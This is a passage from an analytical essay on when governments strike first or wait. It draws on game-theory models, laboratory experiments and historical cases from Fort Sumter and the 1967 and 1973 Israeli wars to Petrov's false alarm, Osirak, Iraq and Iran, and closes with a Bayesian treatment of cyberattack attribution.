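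Communication can still discourage arming. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which governments can send any message without penalty and almost nobody arms, provided that aggressive governments are rare enough. Peaceful governments send conciliatory messages, and so do the most aggressive ones, which hope to arm against an unprepared rival. Moderately tough governments send hostile messages because they care most about finding out what the other side will do. Since this takes many of the governments that would have spread fear out of the conciliatory group, the peaceful ones can accept a small risk of being deceived.

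Baliga and Sjöström think their model may also describe decisions to start a war, but they caution that if the first-strike advantage is large, a government may want to attack even a rival that it expects to wait, and talk then achieves nothing. Talk also can't fix a faulty warning system. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling points out that such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft or an aircraft for a seagull, and that for a given budget, making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely. Each side must then worry about the other's false alarms as well as its intentions. A strict first-move norm reduces the danger from false alarms, at the risk of letting a real attack through.

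### Why more weapons can make waiting harder

Weapons deter a rival from taking something by force, but they also make it more dangerous to wait if the other side attacks first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk*, separate these effects. In their model, larger arsenals always help peace when both sides have complete information. Under strategic risk, where neither side can be sure what the other will do, more weapons can make peace either easier or harder to keep.

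Suppose both sides in the worked example have vulnerable forces and add accurate missiles that can destroy the other's silos, so that a side caught waiting loses 200 instead of 100. If the other losses stay the same, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/8. Mutual waiting is still an equilibrium, and two governments that fully trusted each other would behave as before. But a weaker fear of being attacked is now enough to justify striking first. Adding missiles that would survive a first strike has the opposite effect, because it increases the attacker's losses.

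For the same reason, an agreement to cut weapons can be dangerous. Schelling warned that concern about surprise attack may reverse the usual view of limits on missiles. If each attacking missile has a 90 per cent chance of destroying one on the other side, a country with ten missiles can expect only one to survive an attack by an equal force, while a country with 200 can expect twenty to survive. One surviving missile may be too few to deter an attack, while twenty may be enough. The argument applies to vulnerable missiles, and a country with a few missiles on hidden submarines would not need such a large force.

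Baliga and Sjöström (2017) find in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that one side's aggression encourages the other's when losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression would rather give way. The danger then is a rival that expects a waiting government to back down, so that government needs to show that it will respond if attacked.

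### What people do in the laboratory

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) tested whether people strike out of fear when they have nothing to gain by it. Two strangers sat at separate computers, each with a red button on the screen. According to *What Lies Beneath*, an account of the study on the psychology blog Hey Sigmund, each player received 1,500 points if neither pressed the button. A player who pressed it lost 100 points, and the opponent lost 1,000 and could no longer press. They played only once, so neither could build a reputation or take revenge.

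Simunovic and colleagues found that a "significant proportion" of players attacked, and according to Hey Sigmund, most players whose opponent could attack them did. In her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic says that players could not reasonably expect the other to want to strike. This is a little harsh, because if both players are equally quick to press the button, pressing it is the better choice once the chance that the other will press exceeds about 18 per cent. A player who thought that one stranger in four might panic had a sound reason to strike, and the results suggest that this guess was too low.

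The attackers seem to have acted out of fear, since *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up with 176 participants, found that fear led people to attack and spite did not. The experimenters also sorted participants into arbitrary groups, and players attacked members of the other group no more often than members of their own. That may not hold for real enemies, whose groups have a history with each other.

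*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) used a longer game. Two players built up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, earned much less from then on and could not strike back. The study compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust, and found a strong fear of spite but no pure spite. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that as many as 80 per cent of subjects in that experiment struck. Hostility was considerably lower when the players had come to trust each other.

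Abbink, Dong and Huang then let players buy weapons. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and paired them for thirteen rounds. In each of the first twelve rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. A strike cost 1.50. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all past earnings and 90 per cent of future ones. If both players had the same number, a strike ruined them both, much as a nuclear attack would if both sides could retaliate. A purely selfish player who expected the other to be purely selfish too would never have bought a rocket or struck.

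| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both start equal and see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 |
| Both start equal but rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 |

When players could see each other's rockets and started equal, nobody struck while the numbers were level. One player got ahead in seventeen pairs, and nine of those leaders struck immediately. When the rockets were hidden, there were only three strikes, one of which the player later admitted was a mistake. Players rarely struck in that version because an attacker might unknowingly destroy both sides. Doubt about a rival's strength can therefore discourage an attack, even though doubt about its intentions makes one more tempting. In the pairs that could see each other's rockets and avoided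 a strike, players still spent an average of 10.38 dollars on rockets out of a possible 12.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that unequal strength can help peace, yet a head start of half a rocket made strikes more common. The size of the lead partly reconciles the two. Of the nine unequal pairs that stayed peaceful without trade, seven kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while fifteen of the twenty-one strikes came when the gap was only half a rocket. A player with a narrow lead could lose it in the next round and so had a reason to strike before then, whereas a player with a wide lead could wait more safely. The numbers are small, and the players chose their own gaps, so wide leads may have been more common among peaceful people.

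Trade worked better than one would expect given the head start. In each round, if the two players agreed on the shares, they divided seven dollars and gave up that round's lottery winnings. They almost always split the money evenly, which left each with more than any lottery paid. A strike would have ended these payments. But unlike most trading states, each player traded with the only person who could hurt them, and got all their income from trade in the rounds when they agreed.

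The experiments are good evidence that fear can cause an attack between people who mean no harm, but they do not show how often states would attack. The players risked small sums of money and decided alone, with no advisers, allies or voters to answer to. Most could not talk to each other. A successful strike also removed the threat for good, and players knew in advance what they would lose by striking. Few real attacks are like this, and cyberattacks hardly ever are. These differences ought to make governments more patient than the players were. However, a government may believe that millions of lives depend on striking in time, a pressure to attack that no laboratory can reproduce.

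### When someone else may be watching

The games so far have only two players. In practice, an attack may draw in others, and the attacker may not know who they are. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026), a preprint by a computer scientist at the University of Utah, examines how much this possibility weakens the case for striking first. It starts from the "Dark Forest" argument, made famous by Liu Cixin's novel, that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects. Dam calls a roster of players "open" when no party can be sure it knows of everyone who could intervene.

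In Dam's model, an agent that wants only to survive for as many steps as possible has located a rival. It can strike the rival, collaborate with it or do neither. Unknown parties may attack the agent, help it or strike the rival, and they may decide after seeing what the agent does.

Dam's main example makes the case for striking about as strong as it could be. The agent chooses whether to strike in the first of three steps, knowing that the rival will attack in every later step. Each attack has a 99 per cent chance of ending the agent, while the agent's own strike has a 90 per cent chance of ending the rival. Even when nobody attacks, the agent has only a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step. If nobody else acts, an agent that strikes can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 steps, compared with 1.91 for one that waits, a difference of about 0.722 steps.

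Unknown parties could reverse this. They might eliminate the rival themselves, then protect the agent if it had held back and attack it if it had struck. Dam shows that this could give holding back an advantage of almost 0.9 steps. Striking is therefore sure to remain the better choice in expectation only if the probability that an unknown party acts is no more than

0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) ≈ 0.445.

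The threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred. The benefit of striking levels off over time, because an agent that has removed its rival still faces a 10 per cent risk from other causes in each step. The most a hidden protector could add, however, keeps growing with the number of steps.

If the probability is above the threshold, a different course is better under at least one belief about the unknown parties, but striking is still better under others. A government that put the probability at 60 per cent therefore could not conclude from that alone that it should wait. The same limit applies to a case for waiting that considers only the known rival, and Dam says the results are not a recommendation for any course.

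The long-run figure also depends heavily on the protector, which must be able to make the agent almost certain to survive each step. If no unknown party would help, the threshold barely changes, from 0.471 over two later steps to 0.474 over two hundred. Delay also affects the threshold, which is 0.768 over six later steps if no unknown party's response can arrive before the fifth. Other equally strong assumptions are that the agent knows the chances of survival exactly, sticks to the course it chose and cares only about how long it lasts, and that the unknown parties may respond in whatever way would most upset its calculation.

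The result adds a fairly modest caution for two nuclear powers, because they know which other states could intervene and have some idea how those states would react. It is much harder to list every possible participant on a computer network, and Dam names open networks of autonomous agents as one setting for the problem. A government that disables one group of hackers may not know who else is using the same servers, or what they will do when the servers go down.

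## Historical decisions to wait or to strike first

A government deciding whether to strike first rarely knows the losses and probabilities that a game theorist can assume. It has a few reports, some of them wrong, and it must consider how its allies and citizens will judge it afterwards. Concern about that judgement strongly influenced two of the best-known decisions to wait, though simple two-player games leave it out.

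### Fort Sumter, 1861

When Abraham Lincoln became president in March 1861, seven Southern states had declared they were leaving the United States. About eighty federal soldiers still held Fort Sumter, on a small island in the harbour of Charleston, South Carolina, and were running out of food. According to Macmillan's *Attack on Fort Sumter*, a textbook account, Lincoln had promised at his inauguration to defend federal property and avoid using force unless someone attacked first.

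Sending food to Fort Sumter was dangerous. Digital History's *Decision Making* recounts that in January, Southern gunners had fired on the *Star of the West*, an unarmed merchant ship carrying 200 reinforcements to the fort. Lincoln's advisers disagreed, and several wanted to abandon the fort. He decided to send merchant steamers with warships to protect them. He told South Carolina's governor beforehand that the ships would deliver only provisions, and that if nobody resisted them or attacked the fort, he would send no soldiers or weapons without further notice.

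The Confederates had hoped that Lincoln would evacuate the fort, and they felt betrayed, according to the National Park Service's *Battle of Fort Sumter, April 1861*. Their secretary of war told General Beauregard, the commander at Charleston, to make sure the notice was genuine, demand that the garrison leave, and attack if it refused. Robert Toombs, the Confederate secretary of state, reportedly warned that an attack would cost the South its friends in the North. The Confederates opened fire on 12 April, and the garrison surrendered the next day after a bombardment that killed nobody.

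Lincoln lost a fort of little military value, but the North became far more united behind him. When he called for 75,000 militiamen, many men volunteered, but the call also led four more slave states, including Virginia, to join the Confederacy. Letting the other side fire first won over undecided people in the North. It did much less to persuade people in the upper South, who objected to any use of force against the seceded states.

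Historians still argue over whether Lincoln wanted the Confederates to shoot first. Bunch, in *Who is to blame for first shot?*, traces the accusation to the memoirs of the Confederate president and vice president, who had an obvious interest in making it. James McPherson, in *Tried by War*, thinks Lincoln expected to win however the Confederates responded. American Heritage's *1861 One Hundred and Twenty-Five Years Ago* goes further and claims he knew that sending the ships would lead to war. In May, Lincoln wrote to the expedition's leader that they had both expected the attempt to help their cause even if it failed. The letter shows that he had seen the advantage of being attacked, but not that he hoped for it.

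At Fort Sumter, Lincoln kept to a norm against firing first, leaving the Confederates to choose between shooting and backing down. Many of them thought the garrison's presence in their harbour was already a hostile act. Even so, they could have let him deliver food to the fort and kept negotiating, though this would have meant tolerating a federal flag there for a few more months.

### Israel in 1967 and 1973

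In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Jordan then put its army under Egyptian command. Israel called up its reservists, but most of them had civilian jobs, and it could not keep them in uniform for long without crippling its economy. American intelligence analysts did not expect an Egyptian attack soon, and they thought Israel would win no matter who attacked first. President Lyndon Johnson told the Israeli foreign minister that Israel would not be alone unless it decided to go alone.

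Israel waited about two weeks for diplomacy to work. On 5 June 1967 its air force destroyed around 300 Egyptian aircraft, most of them on the ground, and Israel won the war in six days. The Israeli government first told the Security Council that Egypt had attacked, so it evidently expected to be blamed for firing first. Striking first lost Israel its main supplier of combat aircraft, France. President Charles de Gaulle had warned that France would disapprove of whichever side fired first, and he cut off deliveries. Israel could withstand this because the United States remained friendly and soon replaced France as its main supplier.

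Whether Egypt would have attacked is still in dispute. Yitzhak Rabin, who commanded the Israeli forces, said the following year that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had not wanted war and that the two divisions he first sent into Sinai were too few for an offensive. But the historian Michael Oren describes an Egyptian plan for a surprise attack in late May, which Nasser cancelled at the last moment. RAND's description of the threat as nearly certain therefore seems too strong. The better argument for the strike is that *D*, the extra loss from waiting if an attack was coming, was very large. Israel was narrow, and its air force would have been very vulnerable if caught on the ground.

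Six years later Israel had much better evidence of an attack and decided to wait. During the night before 6 October 1973, a well-placed Egyptian source told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that Egypt and Syria would go to war the next day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, proposed an air strike on Syria for around noon. Prime Minister Golda Meir found the idea tempting but refused, saying that Israel might need help and would get none if it struck first. That morning she told the American ambassador that Israel would not start the war. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, roughly four hours earlier than the source had predicted.

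The first days went badly, and about 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. On 14 October the United States began a large airlift of weapons to Israel. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, is often quoted as saying that Israel would not have received so much as a nail if it had struck first. Historians dispute how much the restraint helped Israel. The airlift took more than a week to start, and the United States also had a Cold War motive for it, since the Soviet Union was already resupplying Egypt and Syria.

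They also disagree about how much a strike would have achieved. Cloud over the front had forced the air force to plan attacks on airfields deep inside Syria instead of the missile batteries near the border, and those attacks would not have stopped the Egyptians from crossing the Suez Canal. The late call-up of reserves probably hurt Israel more than the decision not to strike first. When the fighting began, Israel had fewer than 200 tanks on the Golan Heights against about 1,400 Syrian tanks. A first-move norm allows a government to mobilise, but Israeli leaders had hesitated to order a full call-up partly because others might see it as preparation for an attack.

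Waiting was also less dangerous for Meir than it had been for her predecessor, because Israel had captured the Sinai and the Golan after striking first in 1967 and still held them. An invading army had to cross this occupied territory before it reached most Israeli towns. But the occupation was also the reason that Egypt and Syria attacked.

### Two warships in the Persian Gulf

Naval commanders may have only minutes to make the same choice. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* tracked an approaching Iraqi warplane. Iraqi pilots often flew down the Gulf to attack tankers trading with Iran, and none had deliberately attacked an American ship, so the crew had some reason to think the plane was no threat to them. It fired two missiles. A lookout saw the first seconds before it hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq apologised and called the attack a mistake.

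The American rules of engagement did not require the *Stark*'s captain to wait, since they let him act on hostile intent. The navy's investigators faulted him mainly for being unprepared. The crew had left the ship's anti-missile gun on standby and had been slow to warn the pilot by radio. A captain who intended never to fire first could have corrected both failures. The attack is therefore weak evidence against waiting, because a better-prepared crew might have stopped the missiles after launch.

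Afterwards the navy reminded its captains that their first duty was to protect their ships. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military and civilian planes. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Some of them reported that it was descending toward the ship, although the ship's computers recorded it climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. Most of the crew's radio warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the pilot probably did not realise that the others were meant for him. The captain fired about seven minutes after the plane took off, and all 290 people aboard it died.

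American investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread accurate data. The commander of a nearby frigate, who had judged the plane harmless, later publicly criticised the *Vincennes* for its aggressive conduct. Many Iranians believed that the cruiser's captain had known what he was shooting at. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later, and some historians think fear that the United States had deliberately entered the war influenced its leaders.

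The two incidents illustrate Schelling's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. A captain also has an incentive to put his crew's lives ahead of those of passengers on an unknown aircraft, because he answers to his navy if a missile hits his ship, and nobody in the control room represents the passengers.

### Poison gas in the Second World War

The main powers fighting in Europe stockpiled large amounts of poison gas during the Second World War but hardly used it against each other on the battlefield. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas, but many governments had reserved the right to retaliate, so for them it worked much like a promise not to use gas first. In 1942 Winston Churchill warned that Britain would use gas on Germany if German forces used it against Soviet troops. Franklin Roosevelt said in 1943 that the United States would use such weapons only if its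 enemies did so first.

These promises were fragile. In 1940 British commanders planned to use gas first against German troops if they landed in England. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were falling on London, Churchill asked for a study of gas attacks on German cities. His military chiefs advised against it on practical rather than moral grounds, because Germany would retaliate and gas could slow the Allied advance.

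Germany also secretly had tabun and sarin, nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed. In 1943, one of Hitler's chemical experts mistakenly told him that the Allies probably had them too. This gave Germany another reason to hold back, much as hidden rockets did for the players in the laboratory.

Historians disagree about how much of the restraint to credit to fear of retaliation. Generals on both sides disliked gas because it contaminated ground their own troops needed to cross. The German army also depended on horses, which were hard to protect. But Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate with gas, and the German state murdered millions of people in gas chambers. This pattern suggests that fear of retaliation mattered a good deal, and that moral objections alone did very little to prevent the use of gas.

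An accident in 1943 could have ended the restraint in using gas. German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas, which the Allies had brought in case they needed to retaliate. The gas killed more than eighty people, and doctors did not know at first what was causing the injuries. If Allied commanders had taken this for a German gas attack, they would have had apparent grounds to retaliate, although Germany had not used gas.

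### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and some Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack. Petrov's orders were to pass a warning up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction instead.

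Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. An example with invented numbers shows why the first two points mattered. Suppose the probability of an attack that night was one in 10,000, that one in a hundred real attacks would begin with so few missiles, and that the new system had a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing such a false alarm on a given night. The alarm would then be equally likely with or without an attack, so it should have left the estimate at one in 10,000. A reliable system, or a report of a thousand missiles, would have raised the estimate greatly.

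Petrov later said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Historians dispute how close the false alarm came to causing a war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would probably have waited for ground radar, which would have detected no missiles. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and some writers doubt that leaders so frightened would have waited.

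The Soviet Union could have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating, instead of relying on its sensors, because its missile submarines would have survived to strike back. Waiting would have removed the danger from this error, but if the warning had been true, the country would have lost cities and many land-based missiles.

### Osirak, and Iraq in 2003

Defenders of preventive attacks on weapons programmes usually argue that a later war would be far worse. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad, before it was fuelled. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services opposed the raid. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspections and the presence of French technicians would have made it difficult, though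 perhaps not impossible, to divert material secretly.

The raid set back Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb but probably made Iraq more determined to build one. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on Iraqi sources and found that the programme had been drifting toward a weapons option without a firm mandate. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons programme, this time using enriched uranium. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Foreign governments did not learn how large it was until inspectors searched the country after the 1991 Gulf War.

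Defenders of the raid reply that it forced Iraq onto a slower and more expensive route, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Without the raid, Saddam might have started a serious programme anyway, with a reactor to help him. Nobody can settle this, but the evidence that the raid sped up Iraq's effort is more direct than the evidence that it delayed a bomb. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

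*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper the Pentagon released, finds that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Israel's raid on Osirak offer contradictory lessons about how much pre-emption the world will tolerate. Over Cuba, President John F. Kennedy rejected an immediate air strike on Soviet missiles and used a naval blockade, which won support from governments across Latin America. The Security Council condemned the raid on Osirak, but Israel suffered little lasting punishment for it.

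The discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991 showed American analysts that they had underestimated Iraq, so in 2002 they interpreted missing evidence as a sign of concealment. They reported with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned that November and had found no stockpiles by March 2003. Their leader, Hans Blix, asked for several more months. The United States and its allies invaded because they judged the danger too great to wait for proof.

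After the invasion, a large American-led search found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. About 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and its aftermath. Historians dispute whether officials pressed the analysts toward their conclusions or the analysts mainly deceived themselves. Saddam contributed to the error by staying vague about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. But inspectors were already inside Iraq, so waiting a few months would have carried little risk even if the intelligence had been right, and might have shown that it was wrong.

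### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Both governments acted on what Iran might soon be able to do. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent purity, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons usually require, but the director of US national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

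Before the June strikes, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months if it decided to. After the strikes, the estimate rose to between nine months and a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. It had not changed after two months of the 2026 war, partly because most of the new strikes hit conventional military targets. If these estimates are right, the June strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need, and the first two months of the 2026 war caused no measurable further delay.

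Defenders of the strikes can cite Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). An estimate of nine months to a year assumes that Iran decides to build a bomb and is not interrupted. If Iran expects to be bombed again as soon as it starts, the delay could be much longer.

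But the attacks also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium like Iran's every month. By the eve of the 2026 war, they could not provide any information on the current size or location of Iran's stockpile, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Their last figure was 440.9 kilograms, which could be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. Iran had let them visit nearly all of the unbombed sites but none of the bombed ones. In November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the IAEA did not know exactly where one declared plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

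This loss may matter as much to a government's next decision as the damage to the buildings. A strike can reduce a rival's capabilities while making *p* harder to estimate. A frightened government that can no longer check whether its fears are justified may then strike again on weaker evidence.

The attacks may also have increased Iran's incentive to build a nuclear bomb, as the Tehran Times' *Bombs that pushed Iran across the rubicon* argues. The newspaper is Iranian and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it concedes that no evidence has emerged of a race for a bomb. It notes that the 2026 war began with the killing of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, whose religious ruling had forbidden nuclear weapons, and that his successor has not made his own view clear. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), from the Israeli research institute INSS, reports that Ali Shamkhani, a former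 defence minister, said on television in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s.

Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the clerical assembly that appoints the supreme leader was calling a review of Iran's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty an "unavoidable necessity". The head of Iran's security council said it had made no decision to change nuclear policy. Some of this talk may be a bargaining tactic, and withdrawal also faces serious opposition. In an article that the Iranian news site Tabnak summarises under the headline *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم* ("We must not fall into the trap of building an atomic bomb"), the former diplomat Hossein Mousavian argues that leaving the treaty to build a bomb would invite new attacks before Iran had a credible deterrent.

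The war had done little to force concessions from Iran by the autumn. In July, American analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reports that by September they believed Tehran better understood its own strengths, including its hold over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and the limits of American pressure. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce its government "have not thus far succeeded". That is a fair verdict on the official aims, but an early one, since outsiders took ten years to learn what Iraq had done after Osirak.

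### How often wars begin by pre-emption

Fear of an imminent attack has rarely led states to start wars, although it is prominent in theories of war. Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that began by pre-emption: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. He argued that even in these cases, fear of being struck first was not the only motive.

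*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure. Its best estimate is that 29 per cent of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on how the wars are classified. It finds that the share rose from 15–18 per cent in the nineteenth century to 30–39 per cent after 1945. This count includes preventive wars and Reiter's does not, which explains some of the difference. Together, the two counts suggest that governments start wars over a rival's future strength much more often than over an imminent attack.

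Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that pre-emption is rare because the advantage of striking first seldom exceeds the cost of fighting. Suppose two equal states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, each expects 45 from a surprise attack, and the range of acceptable divisions shrinks from 40–60 to 45–55. The range disappears only when the chance of winning rises above 60 per cent, because the advantage then exceeds the cost of the war. A smaller advantage can still contribute to a war by leaving less room for a deal.

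Reiter gives more weight to politics. Leaders who think an attack is coming often refuse to strike first, as Meir did, because they expect to lose support abroad if others blame them for the war.

### The cases nobody records

These counts include only wars, so they cannot be used to work out how often governments that feared an attack chose to wait. Suppose the list includes three wars in which a government struck first because it seriously feared an imminent attack. With the same three wars on the list, the rate of pre-emption would be one in ten if governments had feared such an attack in thirty crises, and one in a hundred if they had feared it in 300.

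A successful decision to wait may leave no event for historians to record. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. *Historical Trends on Preemption* says that the United States never seriously considered preventive war, probably mainly because of a strong American moral aversion to starting wars. Few people remember this as a decision. Petrov's false alarm stayed secret until after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and there may be others that are still secret.

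The decisions to wait that people remember are often those that led to heavy losses, such as Israel's in 1973, so a collection of famous cases probably makes waiting look more dangerous than it is. However, successful prevention can be just as hard to see. If bombing a reactor stopped a dictator from ever getting a nuclear weapon, historians could not be sure that the bombing was the reason no nuclear war followed. An attack that a rival abandoned for fear of pre-emption would also leave few traces.

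This is a reason to prefer evidence about how a decision was made over a simple tally of outcomes. Meir's stated reasons, the British chiefs' advice on gas and the recordings from the *Vincennes* show what mattered to the people involved, which a count of wars cannot.

### Allies, blame and the first blow

The cases suggest that restraint is most valuable to a government that needs help from undecided people. Lincoln needed the Northern public's support, and Meir needed American weapons. Israel could do without French support in 1967 because it had another backer and won quickly. In 2026 the United States could fight without much help from Spain or Britain, so their objections did not stop it. A very strong state therefore has less reason to keep a first-move norm than a weaker one that depends on allies, unless it expects the war to last.

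People do not always blame the side that shoots first or sympathize with the side that is attacked. After an Iraqi pilot hit the USS *Stark*, President Ronald Reagan called Iran the villain because his government was leaning toward Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War. Restraint is most likely to affect whom others blame if they know about it before the attack. Lincoln sent written notice and Meir informed an ambassador, so neither had to rely on explaining their restraint afterwards.

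The harm a government risks by waiting depends on what the enemy's first strike can destroy. At Fort Sumter, that was one isolated garrison. In 1973, the first strike killed many soldiers and nearly broke the Israeli line on the Golan, but Israel could still recover. Had Israel waited in 1967, a first strike might have destroyed the air force on which its defence relied. Governments can reduce the risk by dispersing aircraft or calling up troops, but some of those preparations may frighten the other side.

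A preventive attack is meant to stop a future threat rather than an imminent one, so its supporters have to show what harm waiting would do. In Iraq in 2003, waiting a few months would have let the inspectors continue their work. According to Reuters, the IAEA had planned to inspect Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the 2025 bombing campaign began. The bombing prevented the visit, and seventeen months later inspectors had still not seen the plant.

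## Deciding whom to answer when the attacker is uncertain

Lincoln and Meir knew who their attacker would be, but a government whose computers have been attacked may have several suspects, and a first-move norm permits force only against the guilty one. In 1998 the US Defense Department found that intruders were taking sensitive data from military networks. The United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq over weapons inspections, and the intrusions came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

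*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case, known as Solar Sunrise, to introduce a model of deterrence with one defender and several possible attackers. The defender sees only a noisy signal of what happened. It gains by punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one.

### Three ways to misread an attack

A false alarm occurs when the defender perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018, hackers hired by the Democratic Party's Michigan branch simulated a Russian intrusion. The Democratic National Committee mistook the simulation for a real attack and told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database.

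A detection failure occurs when the defender does not notice a real attack. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers eventually found the worm because it had spread to computers all over the world.

Misidentification means blaming the wrong party for a real attack, as the Americans did in Solar Sunrise. They made the opposite mistake in 2016, when they first blamed a lone Romanian hacker for the theft of Democratic Party files but later concluded that Russian security agencies had invented him.

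An attacker can cause misidentification with a false flag, an operation designed to look like someone else's. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was easy to blame because it had already hacked Sony Pictures.

### From evidence to a suspect

Suppose part of a country's power grid fails. Before looking at the evidence, the government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that state A attacked it, 30 per cent that state B did and 20 per cent that the failure was an accident. Engineers then find code that resembles A's earlier work. They would expect to find such code after 80 per cent of attacks by A, 30 per cent of attacks by B, which sometimes copies A, and 20 per cent of accidents, because A's old code remains in many networks.

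Under Bayes' rule, the updated probability of each hypothesis is its initial probability times the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses, which here is 0.53.

| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance of this evidence | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A attacked | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
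| State B attacked | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Accident | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

If punishing an innocent state does four times as much harm as punishing the guilty one does good, the threshold is 80 per cent, as in the earlier formula for striking first. The government is only 75 per cent sure, so it should wait. A second clue of the same strength would raise the figure to 90 per cent, so waiting may well settle the matter. But the second clue would have to be independent of the first, because two clues planted by B would be no better evidence than one.

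Now suppose A has been behaving more aggressively, and the government starts with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The same code makes the government 87.5 per cent sure of A's guilt, and it retaliates. The engineers have found nothing new about this attack, so the decision changed only because of A's reputation. In one out of eight such cases, the government will punish an innocent state.

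### Hiding behind a more obvious suspect

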